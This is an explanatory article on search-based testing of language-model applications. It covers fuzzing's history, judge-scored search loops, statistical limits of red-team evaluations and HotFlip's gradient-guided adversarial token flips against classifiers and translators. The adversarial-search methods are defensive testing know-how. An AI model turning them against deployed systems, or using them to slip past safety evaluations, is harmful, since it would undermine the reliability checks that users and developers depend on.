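# Finding failures in language-model applications by discrete search over text inputs

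## What is tested, and how the search loop works

An LLM application, such as a customer-service chatbot or an in-car assistant, is software that sends text to a large language model (LLM) and uses the text it returns. An LLM is a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers usually test these applications with questions written in advance. In search-based testing, a program writes the questions instead. A judge scores each response, and the program uses the scores to choose what to ask next, so that most of its questions are of the kinds the application seems to handle worst.

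*STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) tests in-car assistants at BMW. In one harmless example, a driver asks, "Direct me to an Italian restaurant, rated minimum 4." The assistant returns a model-written sentence offering directions to a pizzeria, along with a database record that lists the pizzeria's cuisine as Italian and its rating as 4.5. This is a good response, but the assistant could also have picked a Chinese restaurant, an Italian one rated 3.5, or one that does not exist, or suggested a route that no car can drive. A misspelling or an unusual phrase in the request might be enough to cause any of these failures.

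The model reads the request as a series of tokens, units of text that are often words or parts of words. Every token comes from the model's vocabulary, a fixed set V with |V| members. Each input that the search proposes is called a candidate. The judge can be a program, a model or a person. A few lines of code can check the cuisine and rating in the database record, but a person or model has to read the sentence to the driver, and in practice this is often a second language model.

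Testers also differ in their access to the model. A tester with white-box access has the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and can compute a gradient, which lists how fast the score changes as each number in the input's representation changes. A tester with black-box access can only send text and read the responses. A company that rents its model from another firm normally has only black-box access.

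### Fuzzing, from random characters to coverage

The approach descends from fuzzing, the practice of feeding a program automatically generated inputs to see whether it breaks. Programmers in the 1950s sometimes used discarded punch cards as test inputs, according to *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026). The name "fuzzing" came later, from an incident during a thunderstorm. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) recount in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* that one of them was working from home over a telephone line when rain filled the line with stray characters. Noise on the line was expected, but it was surprising that it crashed basic Unix programs. Barton Miller's page at the University of Wisconsin-Madison still has the autumn 1988 assignment sheet that lists fuzzing as a project for graduate students.

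A program called fuzz produced random characters, and the researchers fed them to 88 Unix utilities. Depending on the version of Unix, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the utilities crashed or hung. Only crashes and hangs counted as failures. If a utility finished normally, nobody checked whether its output was right.

Random inputs are easy to generate, but they rarely get deep into a program. If a program processes only files that begin with a particular four-byte sequence, a random file has about one chance in 4.3 billion of passing that check. Even when an input passes a check, a blind fuzzer can't detect this unless the program crashes immediately, as Fioraldi, Mantovani and colleagues point out in *Registered Report*, a study of the fuzzer AFL.

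AFL, released in 2013, supplies the missing information. It inserts probes into the program under test to record which jumps the program makes from one block of code to another. According to *american fuzzy lop*, Zalewski's manual for the tool he wrote, AFL takes the next input from a queue, trims it, and makes many altered copies. Any copy that causes a jump not seen before joins the queue. If the program in the example compares its four bytes one at a time, each correct byte causes a new jump, so the fuzzer can find the four in turn, in thousands of tries instead of billions.

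AFL selects inputs for novelty and does not measure how close an input came to causing a crash. In preliminary experiments, Fioraldi and colleagues found that keeping whatever was new worked better than relying on a numerical score alone. This finding is relevant to LLM applications, where current searches rely heavily on scores.

Blind fuzzing is still useful. Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, ran the original fuzz tools and AFL's successor, AFL++, on human-written and AI-written versions of ten Linux utilities. They found 24 distinct failures. AFL++ found more of them, but the old random method found seven crashes that AFL++ did not, three of them in a program that AFL++ could not test. Even the crash-or-hang rule took some judgement to apply. Both versions of the calculator dc seemed to hang on a short input, but they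 were computing a number with hundreds of thousands of digits and would have finished given enough time and memory.

### When the failure is a bad answer

When an assistant wrongly sends a driver to a Chinese restaurant, the program still finishes normally and the operating system detects no error. Fuzzing therefore loses both of the things that made it work on ordinary programs.

Software testers call the part of a test that decides whether a result is correct the oracle. The oracle problem is that for many programs no one knows the right answer in advance. Fuzzers have partial remedies. Zalewski suggests making a program crash on purpose when, for example, two libraries give different results for the same arithmetic. Mathias Payer's lecture slides, *From "What The Fuzz?" To "All The Fuzz!"*, match kinds of bug with tools that detect them, and the entry for logic errors is "Good luck!" Nearly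 every failure in the restaurant example is a logic error. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a research review, describes a newer approach in which a language model either writes the oracle or serves as the oracle by judging the output directly. This makes it possible to test programs that couldn't be tested before, but the oracle can itself be wrong.

The other loss is coverage. A neural network is a sequence of matrix multiplications, each followed by a simple operation on every number in the result. *TensorFuzz* (2018) explains that the network therefore often executes the same lines of code and takes the same branches whatever the input, so a record of the branches taken hardly distinguishes one input from another. *TensorFuzz* uses a different measure of coverage. Most searches against LLM applications use the judge's score as their guide. Unlike a crash, a score can come in degrees,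 so a judge that marks responses from 1 to 5 can rank two acceptable responses, and the search can follow up the worse one.

### What a fixed test set leaves out

Leonard Tang, of the testing company Haize Labs, argued for search at an industry conference in 2025. *Fuzzing in the GenAI Era* (Tang, 2025) describes the usual evaluation, in which experts assemble a "golden dataset" of inputs and correct outputs, and the developer runs the inputs through the application and compares its outputs with the correct ones. Tang objects that the quality of a free-text answer is hard to measure and that a fixed dataset covers only the inputs in it. An application can pass on every one of those inputs and still fail on a slight rewording.

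Tang calls this property brittleness, or "Lipschitz discontinuity". A function f is Lipschitz if there is a constant K such that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K·|x − y| for all x and y, so a small change in the input can cause only a proportionately small change in the output. He means that LLM applications have no such guarantee. The term is loose because it depends on how one measures the distance between two texts, and AI Engineer's *Fuzzing in the GenAI Era*, the written account of the talk, uses it as a metaphor, not a theorem. Tang also distinguishes brittleness from randomness. Language models normally choose each token partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. He argues that repeated calls at temperature zero mostly give the same answer, and that the problem for developers is that similar inputs can get different answers.

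*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, gives the best recent figures on how brittle current models are. Its 544 questions are easy for people and come in 136 families of four, each made up of an original and three close variants with names changed, clauses reordered or a picture rearranged. Each question was put to 18 models six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. A stricter measure is the probability that a model gets all sixteen answers right when it tries each of the four questions in a family four times. On that measure the same five models averaged 85.8%, with a low of 80.5% and a high of 92.4%, the latter for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

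The strict measure is designed to penalize occasional errors heavily. If a model gets a question right c times out of six, the chance that four tries drawn from the six are all correct is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. One error in six tries gives 5/15, or a third. The family's score is the product over its four questions. Some of the drop from the single-try figure therefore comes from requiring every try to be correct. If each try had an independent 3% chance of error, a model would get all sixteen right only about 61% of the time. The leading models do much better than that because their errors cluster on particular questions.

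That bunching is the part of the evidence that supports Tang. For each of the top twelve models, 61% to 85% of the families with any error had errors on exactly one question, and the model got the other three right on all six tries. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question. The 18 models gave 78 wrong answers to it in 108 tries, and 11 to the other three questions combined. A test set that contained only one of those three would have shown very few errors.

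The rest of the evidence supports Tang less. Averaged over all the models, only about half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from questions that a model failed every time. The rest came from questions that it answered correctly on some runs and not others, the randomness that Tang plays down. This does not refute Tang, because Kelly and colleagues used the providers' default settings and not temperature zero. But it does mean that anyone testing an application at its default settings should run a candidate several times before calling it a failure.

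The benchmark also overstates the problem for an assistant that handles only text. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already answered wrongly, though they wrote them before the release of 16 of the 18 models tested. More than half of the questions include an image, and visual perception errors account for 73% of the wrong answers. On the text-only families, the top nine models scored between 83% and 97% on the strict measure. A variant may also have a different correct answer from the original, so the variants are related questions but not always rewordings. Even so, a model that can plainly do a task still fails on some versions of it, and nobody could have predicted which ones from the versions it passed.

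### The loop

Tang's remedy is to go looking for the bad neighbours. He describes the task as "just discrete optimization". Optimisation means finding the input that makes some number, the objective, as high or as low as possible. It is discrete here because text changes one whole token at a time; no request lies halfway between "Italian" and "Chinese". Trying every possible text is out of the question, so the search needs guidance, and it gets it from a loop of five steps:

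1. Propose a candidate, using what earlier candidates have shown.
2. Run the application on it and collect the response.
3. Have the judge score the response.
4. Record the score, and let it influence the next proposal.
5. Repeat until a failure turns up or the search budget, the number of queries or the time allowed, runs out.

An invented run on the restaurant request shows what the fourth step contributes. Suppose the judge scores responses from 1 to 5, and the developer counts 2 or below as a failure. The original request and a version with a spelling mistake both score 5. A third version, which mentions the rating in passing at the start of a long sentence, scores 4 because the reply names the right restaurant but leaves out its rating. A fixed test set would record three passes. Because the long sentence lowered the score, the search drops the spelling mistakes and tries more long sentences.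 One of them returns a restaurant rated 3.6, and the judge gives that response a 2, which counts as a failure.

The search works only if a slightly worse score is a sign that the input is close to one that causes a failure. This was true in the invented run, where a reply that omitted the rating was related to the assistant's tendency to ignore the rating. Had the two been unrelated, the search would have done no better than random guessing, and perhaps worse.

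The loop can also use up its budget without finding a failure. AI Engineer notes that this does not prove the application correct, so Tang's claim that such an application is "essentially ready for production" is too strong. The result also gives no estimate of reliability, because a guided search does not draw its candidates at random. If a tester instead drew 1,000 requests at random from real traffic and none failed, the tester could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of such requests fail, provided the judge misses no failures.

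### The problem in symbols

Sorokin and colleagues define a search-based testing problem as a set of four things, P = (AUT, D, F, O):

- AUT is the application under test.
- D is the search domain, the set of all candidates x that the search may propose. They describe each candidate by n numbers, so D is a part of ℝⁿ. A search that edits tokens directly would take D to be a set of token sequences.
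- F is the scoring function, which they call the fitness function. It gives each candidate m scores, F(x) = (f₁(x), …, fₘ(x)), one for each criterion.
- O is the failure oracle, which turns the scores into a verdict: 1 for a failure, 0 otherwise.

The goal is to find candidates x for which O(F(x)) = 1. The invented run had a single score, the judge's mark, and O returned 1 when the mark was 2 or less. A developer could also use two scores, one for the cuisine and one for the rating, and have O report a failure when either is too low.

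F guides the search, but only O determines what counts as a failure, so a search can lower the scores for hours without finding any failures. To compute F(x), the tester has to turn x into text, run the application and call the judge, and each of these steps can go wrong separately. The notation also gives every candidate one fixed value, but a candidate has no such value if the application answers the same request differently on different days. The flickering answers in *Humanity's First Exam* expose this problem.

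The choice of D determines the kind of test. Tang distinguishes fuzzing in the general sense, which tries reasonable variations on what customers normally ask, from adversarial testing, which imitates someone trying to make the application misbehave. For the restaurant assistant, D would contain misspellings, slang and roundabout requests for fuzzing, and adversarial testing would add text that no driver looking for a restaurant would type. The application, the judge and the oracle can stay the same in both.

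Customers may already be running into the failures found on plausible requests, but a failure that depends on a contrived input matters only if somebody has a reason to contrive it. That is a serious worry for a bank and less of one for a restaurant finder. In either case, a developer cannot estimate the failure rate from the number of failures found, because the search targets inputs that are expected to cause failures.

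## Why trying every input is impossible

The most thorough way to test an application would be to run it on every possible input. Each token in an input can be any of the |V| tokens in the vocabulary, so there are |V|^L possible inputs of L tokens. Meta's Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which gives 128,000¹⁰, or about 10⁵¹, inputs of ten tokens. A machine that ran a billion tests a second, far faster than any real one, would need about 10⁴² seconds to test them all, while the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

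| Tokens in the input | Possible inputs | Time at a billion tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 16 seconds |
| 3 | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | 24 days |
| 4 | 2.7 × 10²⁰ | 8,500 years |
| 5 | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 billion years |
| 10 | 1.2 × 10⁵¹ | 4 × 10³⁴ years |

Even a short request can be longer than ten tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, gives an average of 3.94 characters per token for English text. At that rate, the request for an Italian restaurant is about 13 tokens long, and there are more than 10⁶⁶ sequences of that length.

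The number of possible inputs depends much more on input length than on vocabulary size. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) lists 32,000 tokens for Llama 2 and 200,019 for GPT-4o. Ten tokens give about 10⁴⁵ inputs with the smaller vocabulary and 10⁵³ with the larger, a difference of about 10⁸ times. Adding two tokens to a Llama 3 input multiplies the number of possible inputs by about 10¹⁰. Tang also used Llama 3 in his talk to show that brute force is hopeless, but his wording made 128,000 sound like the length of an input. AI Engineer points out that 128,000 is the vocabulary size, and so the number of choices at each position.

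### Keeping only fluent text

Nearly all of these sequences are gibberish, and a developer may not care how a restaurant finder responds to gibberish. Suppose the tester keeps only texts that a person might write, and that about 20 tokens could plausibly come next at each point. That still leaves 20³⁰, or about 10³⁹, texts of 30 tokens, the length of a sentence or two.

The figure of 20 is an assumption, but measurements are fairly close to it. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.3 70B over 925 stories posted on Reddit and recorded the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next. The negative natural logarithm of that probability averaged 2.56. A choice among k equally likely tokens would give ln k, so predicting the next token was about as hard as guessing among e^2.56, or 13, equally likely ones.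 With 13 in place of 20, thirty tokens still give more than 10³³ texts, and the imaginary machine would need millions of times the age of the universe.

Requests for directions are probably more predictable than fiction, but the number of choices per token would have to be far smaller to make testing every request practical. Even two choices per token would give about a billion texts of thirty tokens. Testing them all at five seconds each, a more realistic speed for an LLM application, would take about 170 years.

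Some models do average fewer than two likely choices per token when they write. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, call the effective number of choices per token the branching factor, B. They contrast the |V|^N possible sequences of N tokens with the roughly B^N that a model is at all likely to produce. They found that at the start of a response, B can drop from 12 in a base model, which has only learned to continue text, to 1.2 in a version trained to act as an assistant. If B stayed at 1.2, there would be only about 240 likely texts of thirty tokens. A tester who asked such a model for restaurant requests could run them all in twenty minutes, but only because the model writes so few of the things that drivers say, and the failures may be among the requests it never writes.

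### Listing features instead of texts

Sorokin and colleagues make the search space smaller by listing features of a request, such as its tone or the cuisine it asks for, and leaving the wording to a language model. In their illustration, eight features with five values each still give 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations. At five seconds a test, trying them all would take over 22 days of continuous running.

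Their real feature lists give totals well below and well above this figure. Their test of how models respond to unsafe requests also has eight features, but most have fewer than five values, so there are only 5,600 combinations. A tester could run them all in under eight hours at the same speed. The navigation tests have 13 features and 11,664,000 combinations, which would take almost two years. A follow-up paper, *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026), adds an assistant that controls the car's windows, lights and climate. Its tests have 18 features and 1.87 billion combinations, which would take close to 300 years.

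Testing all 5,600 combinations of features would still not cover every request, because each combination can be worded in many ways. For example, there are many ways to ask politely for a highly rated Italian restaurant. If every combination passed, the tester would know only that one wording of each had passed once.

### What random tests can establish

A tester who cannot run every input can run a random sample instead. If a fraction p of requests cause a failure, one random request passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent random requests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 0.3%, 1,000 tests would all pass only about 5% of the time, because 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, and at higher rates they would all pass even less often. After 1,000 tests with no failures, the tester can therefore rule out failure rates above about 0.3% with 95% confidence, meaning that the procedure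 wrongly rules out the true rate at most one time in twenty.

Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says that drug companies use this rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and warns that the drug may still cause them.

An assistant that handles a million requests a day could fail 3,000 times a day and still stay within the 0.3% bound. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how often a faulty model would pass by luck. If one prompt in a thousand produces a harmful response, a set of 520 prompts will produce none 59.4% of the time. Reducing that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, or about 30,000 if only one prompt in ten thousand produces a harmful response. At five seconds per prompt, these tests would take about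 four hours and 42 hours. Random testing is therefore practical for moderately rare failures, but testing for one-in-a-million failures would take three million prompts, or nearly six months.

If a sample of any size contains no failures, the true failure rate could still be either zero or very small. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the standard method cannot give a lower bound above zero until sampling produces a harmful response, which takes an enormous number of samples when failures are rare.

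The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose a tester writes 100 templates and fills in each one ten ways. Tests from the same template tend to pass or fail together, so the 1,000 tests provide less information than 1,000 independent ones would. The standard correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tests per template and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the 1,000 tests are equivalent to about 526 independent tests, and the bound rises to nearly 0.6%. Kaur considers this use of the correction a rough approximation and recommends calculating the reported bound from a statistical model that includes the correlation.

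Finally, the bound applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes a system that turns plain English into SysML v2, a modelling language for engineers. All 604 test cases ended without errors, which puts the failure rate below about 0.5%, but the paper limits this bound to cases from the same mixture of prompts and models. The rate on other inputs could be anything. For example, if an assistant failed on every request in Bavarian dialect, a tester who sampled only standard German could run 1,000 clean tests and report a correct bound, but the assistant would still be useless to many drivers around Munich.

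### Why a clean search gives no such bound

A guided search uses earlier results to choose its next test, so the tests are not independent and the chance of a failure changes from one to the next. Suppose a search tries 1,000 candidates and finds no failures. The application may be nearly faultless, or an early score of 4 may have led the search to spend 990 tests rewording one long sentence that the assistant handles well. Putting n = 1,000 into the formula would give 0.3% in both cases, but neither result would be valid because the formula assumes independent tests.

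Kaur argues that a tester who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each in light of the last response, has run only one trial. If the tester repeats the whole campaign from scratch with a new random seed each time, the formula can be applied with each campaign as a trial. After five campaigns with no failures, the upper bound on the chance that another would find one is about 45%. Lowering that bound to 5% takes 59 such campaigns. The bound applies to how often the search finds a failure, not how often drivers' requests fail.

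A clean search, meaning one that finds no harmful output, can still be strong evidence that a model is acceptable if the tester knows how good the search is. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a search finds harmful output in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so a clean result is nine times as likely from an acceptable model as from an unsafe one. A tester using random prompts would need about 4,400 of them, all without harmful output, to get equally strong evidence. This assumes that one prompt in a thousand produces harmful output from an unsafe model and one in two thousand from an acceptable one. But if the search finds harmful output in 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, the ratio falls from nine to 1.5. Measuring these rates requires running the search on models whose faults the tester already knows, and Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports the rates.

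People who fuzz ordinary programs have the same problem. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrowed a solution from ecology. He treats each kind of program behaviour as a species, and uses the number of species seen only once or twice to estimate the chance that the next input will reveal a new one. Feedback in the fuzzer AFL biases the sample, but in experiments on six programs the estimates still became more accurate as the tests accumulated. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, later analysed this bias, which arises because the chance of finding a particular error grows during a campaign, and designed estimators that account for it. These methods estimate what the fuzzer would find if it kept running. They do not estimate how often users would run into a failure, because users do not choose their inputs the way AFL does.

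### What makes guided search possible

A guided search can sometimes find in a few hundred tests a failure that random testing would probably miss. This requires scores that vary by degree, nearby inputs with related scores, and a search space much smaller than |V|^L. The first two requirements correspond to neutrality and ruggedness, two standard measures in optimisation. Neutrality is the extent to which small changes leave the score exactly the same, and ruggedness is how sharply small changes shift it. *Diagnosing Optimizer-Landscape Interaction via Representation in Subset Selection Multitasking* (2026), a study of software that works out fingerings for piano music, uses both measures.

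Graded scores distinguish a narrow pass from an easy one. Sorokin and colleagues had their judge score safety from 0 to 1 during the search, because pass or fail alone gave too little guidance, and asked for a pass-or-fail verdict only afterwards. If every candidate simply passes, the search is random until the first failure, which takes 1/p tests on average, where p is the chance that a random candidate fails. A graded scale does not help much if the judge gives almost every response 5 out of 5, which leaves the search on a plateau, the extreme case of neutrality.

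When nearby inputs have related scores, a search can use a low score to decide where to look next. *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) measured this relationship for the standing instructions that developers give a model, not for test inputs, by comparing how far apart two instructions were in meaning with how much the model's accuracy differed between them. In a task that involved labelling financial terms, accuracy stayed related over about four times the distance that it did in writing financial formulas or operating apps. Each accuracy figure averaged many examples, whereas a test input often gets its score from a single response, so in a search for failures, scores may well vary more between nearby inputs.

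This requirement is awkward for Tang's argument. If LLM applications are as brittle as he says, the quality of one response is little help in predicting the quality of the next, so the search has little to guide it. In *Humanity's First Exam*, models often got three questions in a family right every time and failed on the fourth. Brittleness is a good reason to distrust a fixed test set, but extreme brittleness would make guided search ineffective too. Real applications do not seem to be that brittle. In their follow-up, Sorokin and colleagues found that guided searches detected substantially more failures than random sampling in nearly all of 18 configurations, which would be hard to explain if the scores carried no information.

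Zhu and colleagues observe that no method for improving prompts searches all |V|^L token sequences. The methods search only coherent instructions, much as a feature list limits the search to certain kinds of requests. The smaller space may leave out the failures. If long sentences confuse the restaurant assistant and sentence length is not on the feature list, the search will find that weakness only by luck.

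A tester can also shrink the space by starting from a real request and changing one token at a time. The 13-token restaurant request has 13 × 127,999, or about 1.7 million, neighbours of this kind. That is far fewer than 10⁶⁶, but testing them all at five seconds each would still take 96 days. The tester needs a faster way to guess which changes are worth testing, and with white-box access a gradient can provide one.

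## Choosing a change by gradient: HotFlip

In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) showed how to use a single gradient to estimate the effect of every one-symbol change to a text. They tested this mainly on text classifiers and mostly changed single characters. Later searches that use gradients to choose replacement tokens in a language model's input rely on the same estimate.

A search against a classifier needs no separate judge, because each test item comes with its correct label. The objective is the model's loss, J = −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. The loss rises as p falls, from about 0.1 when p is 90% to about 0.69 when p is 50%.

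### Estimating every change at once

A gradient describes the effect of a small change in a number. Since a letter can't change slightly, HotFlip writes each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for each symbol in the alphabet. The entry for the symbol present is 1 and all the others are 0. In a three-letter alphabet, a is (1, 0, 0), b is (0, 1, 0) and c is (0, 0, 1). The network does arithmetic on these numbers, so it can also process values in between, such as (0.5, 0.5, 0), that correspond to no letter. The loss therefore has a slope with respect to every entry.

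Let x be all the one-hot vectors of a text, and let x(i, s) be the entry for symbol s at position i. Replacing a with b at position i lowers x(i, a) from 1 to 0 and raises x(i, b) from 0 to 1. The whole change is a vector v with −1 in the first of these entries, +1 in the second and 0 everywhere else. If the loss followed a straight line, it would change by the slope for each entry times the change in that entry, which gives

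J(x + v) − J(x) ≈ ∇J(x) · v = ∂J/∂x(i, b) − ∂J/∂x(i, a).

This is a first-order estimate, meaning it uses the slopes and ignores curvature. One forward pass and one backward pass through the model give all the slopes. For a text of L characters, the search can then rank all L(|V| − 1) possible flips by subtracting slopes, without running the model on any of the resulting texts.

Suppose a two-category classifier reads the text "ab" and gives the correct label a probability of 90%, a loss of about 0.1. The backward pass returns these invented slopes:

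| Position | Current letter | Slope for a | Slope for b | Slope for c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| 2 | b | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Changing the first letter to b should raise the loss by 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, and changing it to c should lower it by 0.2. Changing the second letter to a should raise the loss by 0.4, and changing it to c should raise it by 0.1. The best single flip therefore gives "aa", with an estimated loss of 0.5. At that loss, the correct label has a probability of 61%, so the classifier would still choose it.

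The estimate is often inaccurate. In their survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) point out that it assumes the loss is nearly linear and the rest of the text stays fixed. They think neither assumption holds in most cases, but that the search usually succeeds anyway. The search needs only a rough ranking of the flips, and it can check the loss by running the model on the few it picks.

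Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, tested the estimate on a German-to-English translation system. They made the best estimated flip in every word of each test sentence and compared the predicted rise in loss with the true one. The rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. This is weaker support for the estimate than it looks, because the test compared whole sentences, while a search has to rank flips within one sentence. The predicted and true rises were also both sums over words, so long sentences would tend to score high on both.

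### Combining several changes

One flip is often not enough, and the best first flip may not belong to the best pair. HotFlip therefore uses beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best partial solutions at each step. That number is called the beam width. With a width of two, the search in the example keeps both "aa", with an estimated gain of 0.4, and "bb", with a gain of 0.2, and computes new slopes for each. Suppose the best next flip from "aa" adds only 0.1, while changing the second letter of "bb" to c adds 0.7. The total gain for "bc" is 0.9, which brings the estimated loss to 1.0 and the probability of the correct label down to 37%. A search that kept only "aa" would have reached a total gain of just 0.5.

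In the original method, the score of a sequence of flips is the sum of their estimated gains, each computed on the text just before that flip. In their translation study, Ebrahimi and colleagues instead added the estimated gain of the next flip to the true loss after the previous flips, which the forward pass computes anyway. This worked better for translation, although it had made almost no difference to the success rate in the original experiments.

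The saving over exact search is large. Take a text of L = 200 characters, an alphabet of |V| = 96 symbols, a limit of r = 20 flips and a beam width of b = 10:

| Method | Formula | Passes through the model |
|---|---|---|
| Try every combination of flips | C(L, r) × \|V\|^r | about 7 × 10⁶⁶ forward |
| Beam search, running the model on every possible flip | brL\|V\| | 3,840,000 forward |
| Beam search, estimating by gradient | br | 200 forward and 200 backward |

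A backward pass typically takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the gradient method needs roughly 6,400 times less computation than exact beam search. The number of passes it needs also doesn't depend on the size of the alphabet, which matters far more for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens than for 96 characters.

Ebrahimi and colleagues timed both kinds of beam search on 100 short texts, using a beam width of 10 for the gradient version and 5 for the exact version. Both made the classifier mislabel every text. When one flip was enough, the gradient search took 0.11 seconds and the exact search took 10.3 seconds. When three or more were needed, the gradient search took 2.7 seconds and the exact search took 705 seconds. But the exact search succeeded with a single flip on 59% of the texts, compared with 34% for the gradient search, which needed about one more flip on average.

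Some later methods use the gradient to draw up a shortlist, then run the model on each entry. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this approach with shortlists of 50 tokens on six small language models from the GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families. In all six, the chosen tokens raised the loss more than random tokens in the same positions. On the smallest GPT-2 model, with up to 30% of tokens changed, the average loss was 11.03 for the chosen tokens and 8.52 for the random ones. With a shortlist of one, where the gradient alone determines the token, the average loss was only 8.91, so most of the advantage seems to have come from running the model on the shortlisted tokens.

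### The news classifier

The main experiment used news items in four categories: world, sports, business, and science and technology. The classifier read each word character by character and was trained on 120,000 items. The search could change up to 10% of an item's characters, with at most one change per word. It could not turn a word into another word in the vocabulary, since that would be more likely to change the meaning.

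Ebrahimi and colleagues counted a search as successful only if the classifier chose a wrong category with confidence at or above a set threshold. Even with the threshold at 0.9, the search succeeded on more than 90% of the items that the classifier had originally got right. With the threshold at 0.5, it changed roughly 4% of the characters on average. In one item, about the hundredth birthday of the South African township of Soweto, changing a single letter switched the classifier's label from world news, with 57% confidence, to science and technology, with 95% confidence.

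Comparing HotFlip with random changes shows how much the gradient contributed. The same number of random changes succeeded on only 2.7% of items at a confidence of 0.5. A beam search that used random numbers in place of the gradient succeeded on 6.2%, so beam search contributed little without the gradient.

The alterations affected people much less than they affected the classifier. In a poster on the work, Ebrahimi, Lowd and colleagues report that participants' median accuracy at naming the category fell from 87.49% on the original items to 85.71% on the altered ones. So the correct label had usually stayed the same, and the classifier's new answers were real errors. Readers probably noticed the misspellings, but the test did not measure this.

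The gradient is less useful when a system breaks easily. In the translation study, random insertions into French sentences did almost as much damage as insertions chosen by gradient. The resulting translations scored 4.85 and 4.74 respectively on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. The gradient helped much more when the goal was to remove one chosen word from the translation. Successful gradient searches changed 1.9 characters on average, against 7.7 for random ones, and the gradient method made about a quarter as many queries. It took about as long to run, though, because it also had to compute and sort the slopes.

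### Training on the failures

Developers can fix the failures they find with adversarial training, which generates altered texts while the model is learning and trains the model to give them their original, correct labels. With this training, the success rate of a HotFlip search limited to flips fell from 98.16% to 69.32%, and the classifier became slightly more accurate on unaltered news.

The training clearly helped, but the search still succeeded on more than two thirds of the items. One reason is that the search used in training was weaker than the beam search used in the test. To save time, it chose all its flips from a single gradient. The result also covers only character flips, and a model that resists those may still fail on an unusual phrase.

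Such a repair can be narrow. In the translation study, training a French-to-English system on keyboard typos raised its BLEU score on text with such typos from 12.12 to 35.97, but its score on words with shuffled letters stayed below 5, and its score on natural misspellings fell from 19.17 to 17.30. Training on changes chosen by gradient carried over better to other errors. The system trained this way scored 31.18 on keyboard typos, which it had never seen, but only 7.78 on shuffled letters.

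More recent models show the same pattern. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) studies reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training. The search edited a poor answer until it outscored a better one. HotFlip training reduced the success rate of a HotFlip search from 95.3% to 68.3% and raised the average number of editing steps from 94 to 258. When another language model proposed the replacement words, the success rate fell only from 99.3% to 97.0%, although the search needed more steps.

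Tamber and colleagues also found that the apparent strength of a repair depends heavily on the search budget. They trained a document-retrieval model to resist simple edits such as swapped characters and repeated words. After this training, a beam search with a width of 8 and a limit of 128 steps succeeded 9% of the time, down from 72%. With twice the width, twice as many variants tried from each text and a limit of 512 steps, the search succeeded 78% of the time against the same trained model. The 69.32% in the HotFlip experiment also comes from a single search budget, and a larger budget might have raised it.

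Sometimes the training does not help. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) added 7,382 altered film reviews to a classifier's training data and found no significant change in its resistance to the search that had produced them. They had collected the reviews once, before the training, whereas adversarial training keeps generating new examples against the model as it changes. This may explain the difference, though the two studies also used different models and different kinds of changes. Adding a list of old failures to the training data is closer to what Morris and colleagues did.

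### Why whole words were harder

HotFlip can replace whole words the same way it replaces characters, and a larger vocabulary doesn't require more passes through the model. But a new word often changes the correct answer. A reader can usually recognize a misspelled "Italian", but if the search replaces "Italian" with "Chinese", the assistant should recommend a different restaurant.

When Ebrahimi and colleagues tested a classifier that labels text as positive or negative, they therefore allowed only replacements that met constraints meant to preserve meaning. The search found just 41 examples, or 2% of the test items the classifier had labelled correctly.

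Morris and colleagues found the same problem in TextFooler, a search that swaps words for synonyms without using a gradient. It changed the classifier's label on 86.6% of film reviews, but people were on average unsure whether the altered reviews meant the same as the originals. The researchers then tightened the constraints until people agreed that the meaning was preserved, and added a grammar checker. The success rate fell to 10.6% on film reviews, and by more than 70 percentage points on each of the other four datasets. Many of the original successes were probably not classifier errors, because the review's meaning had changed.

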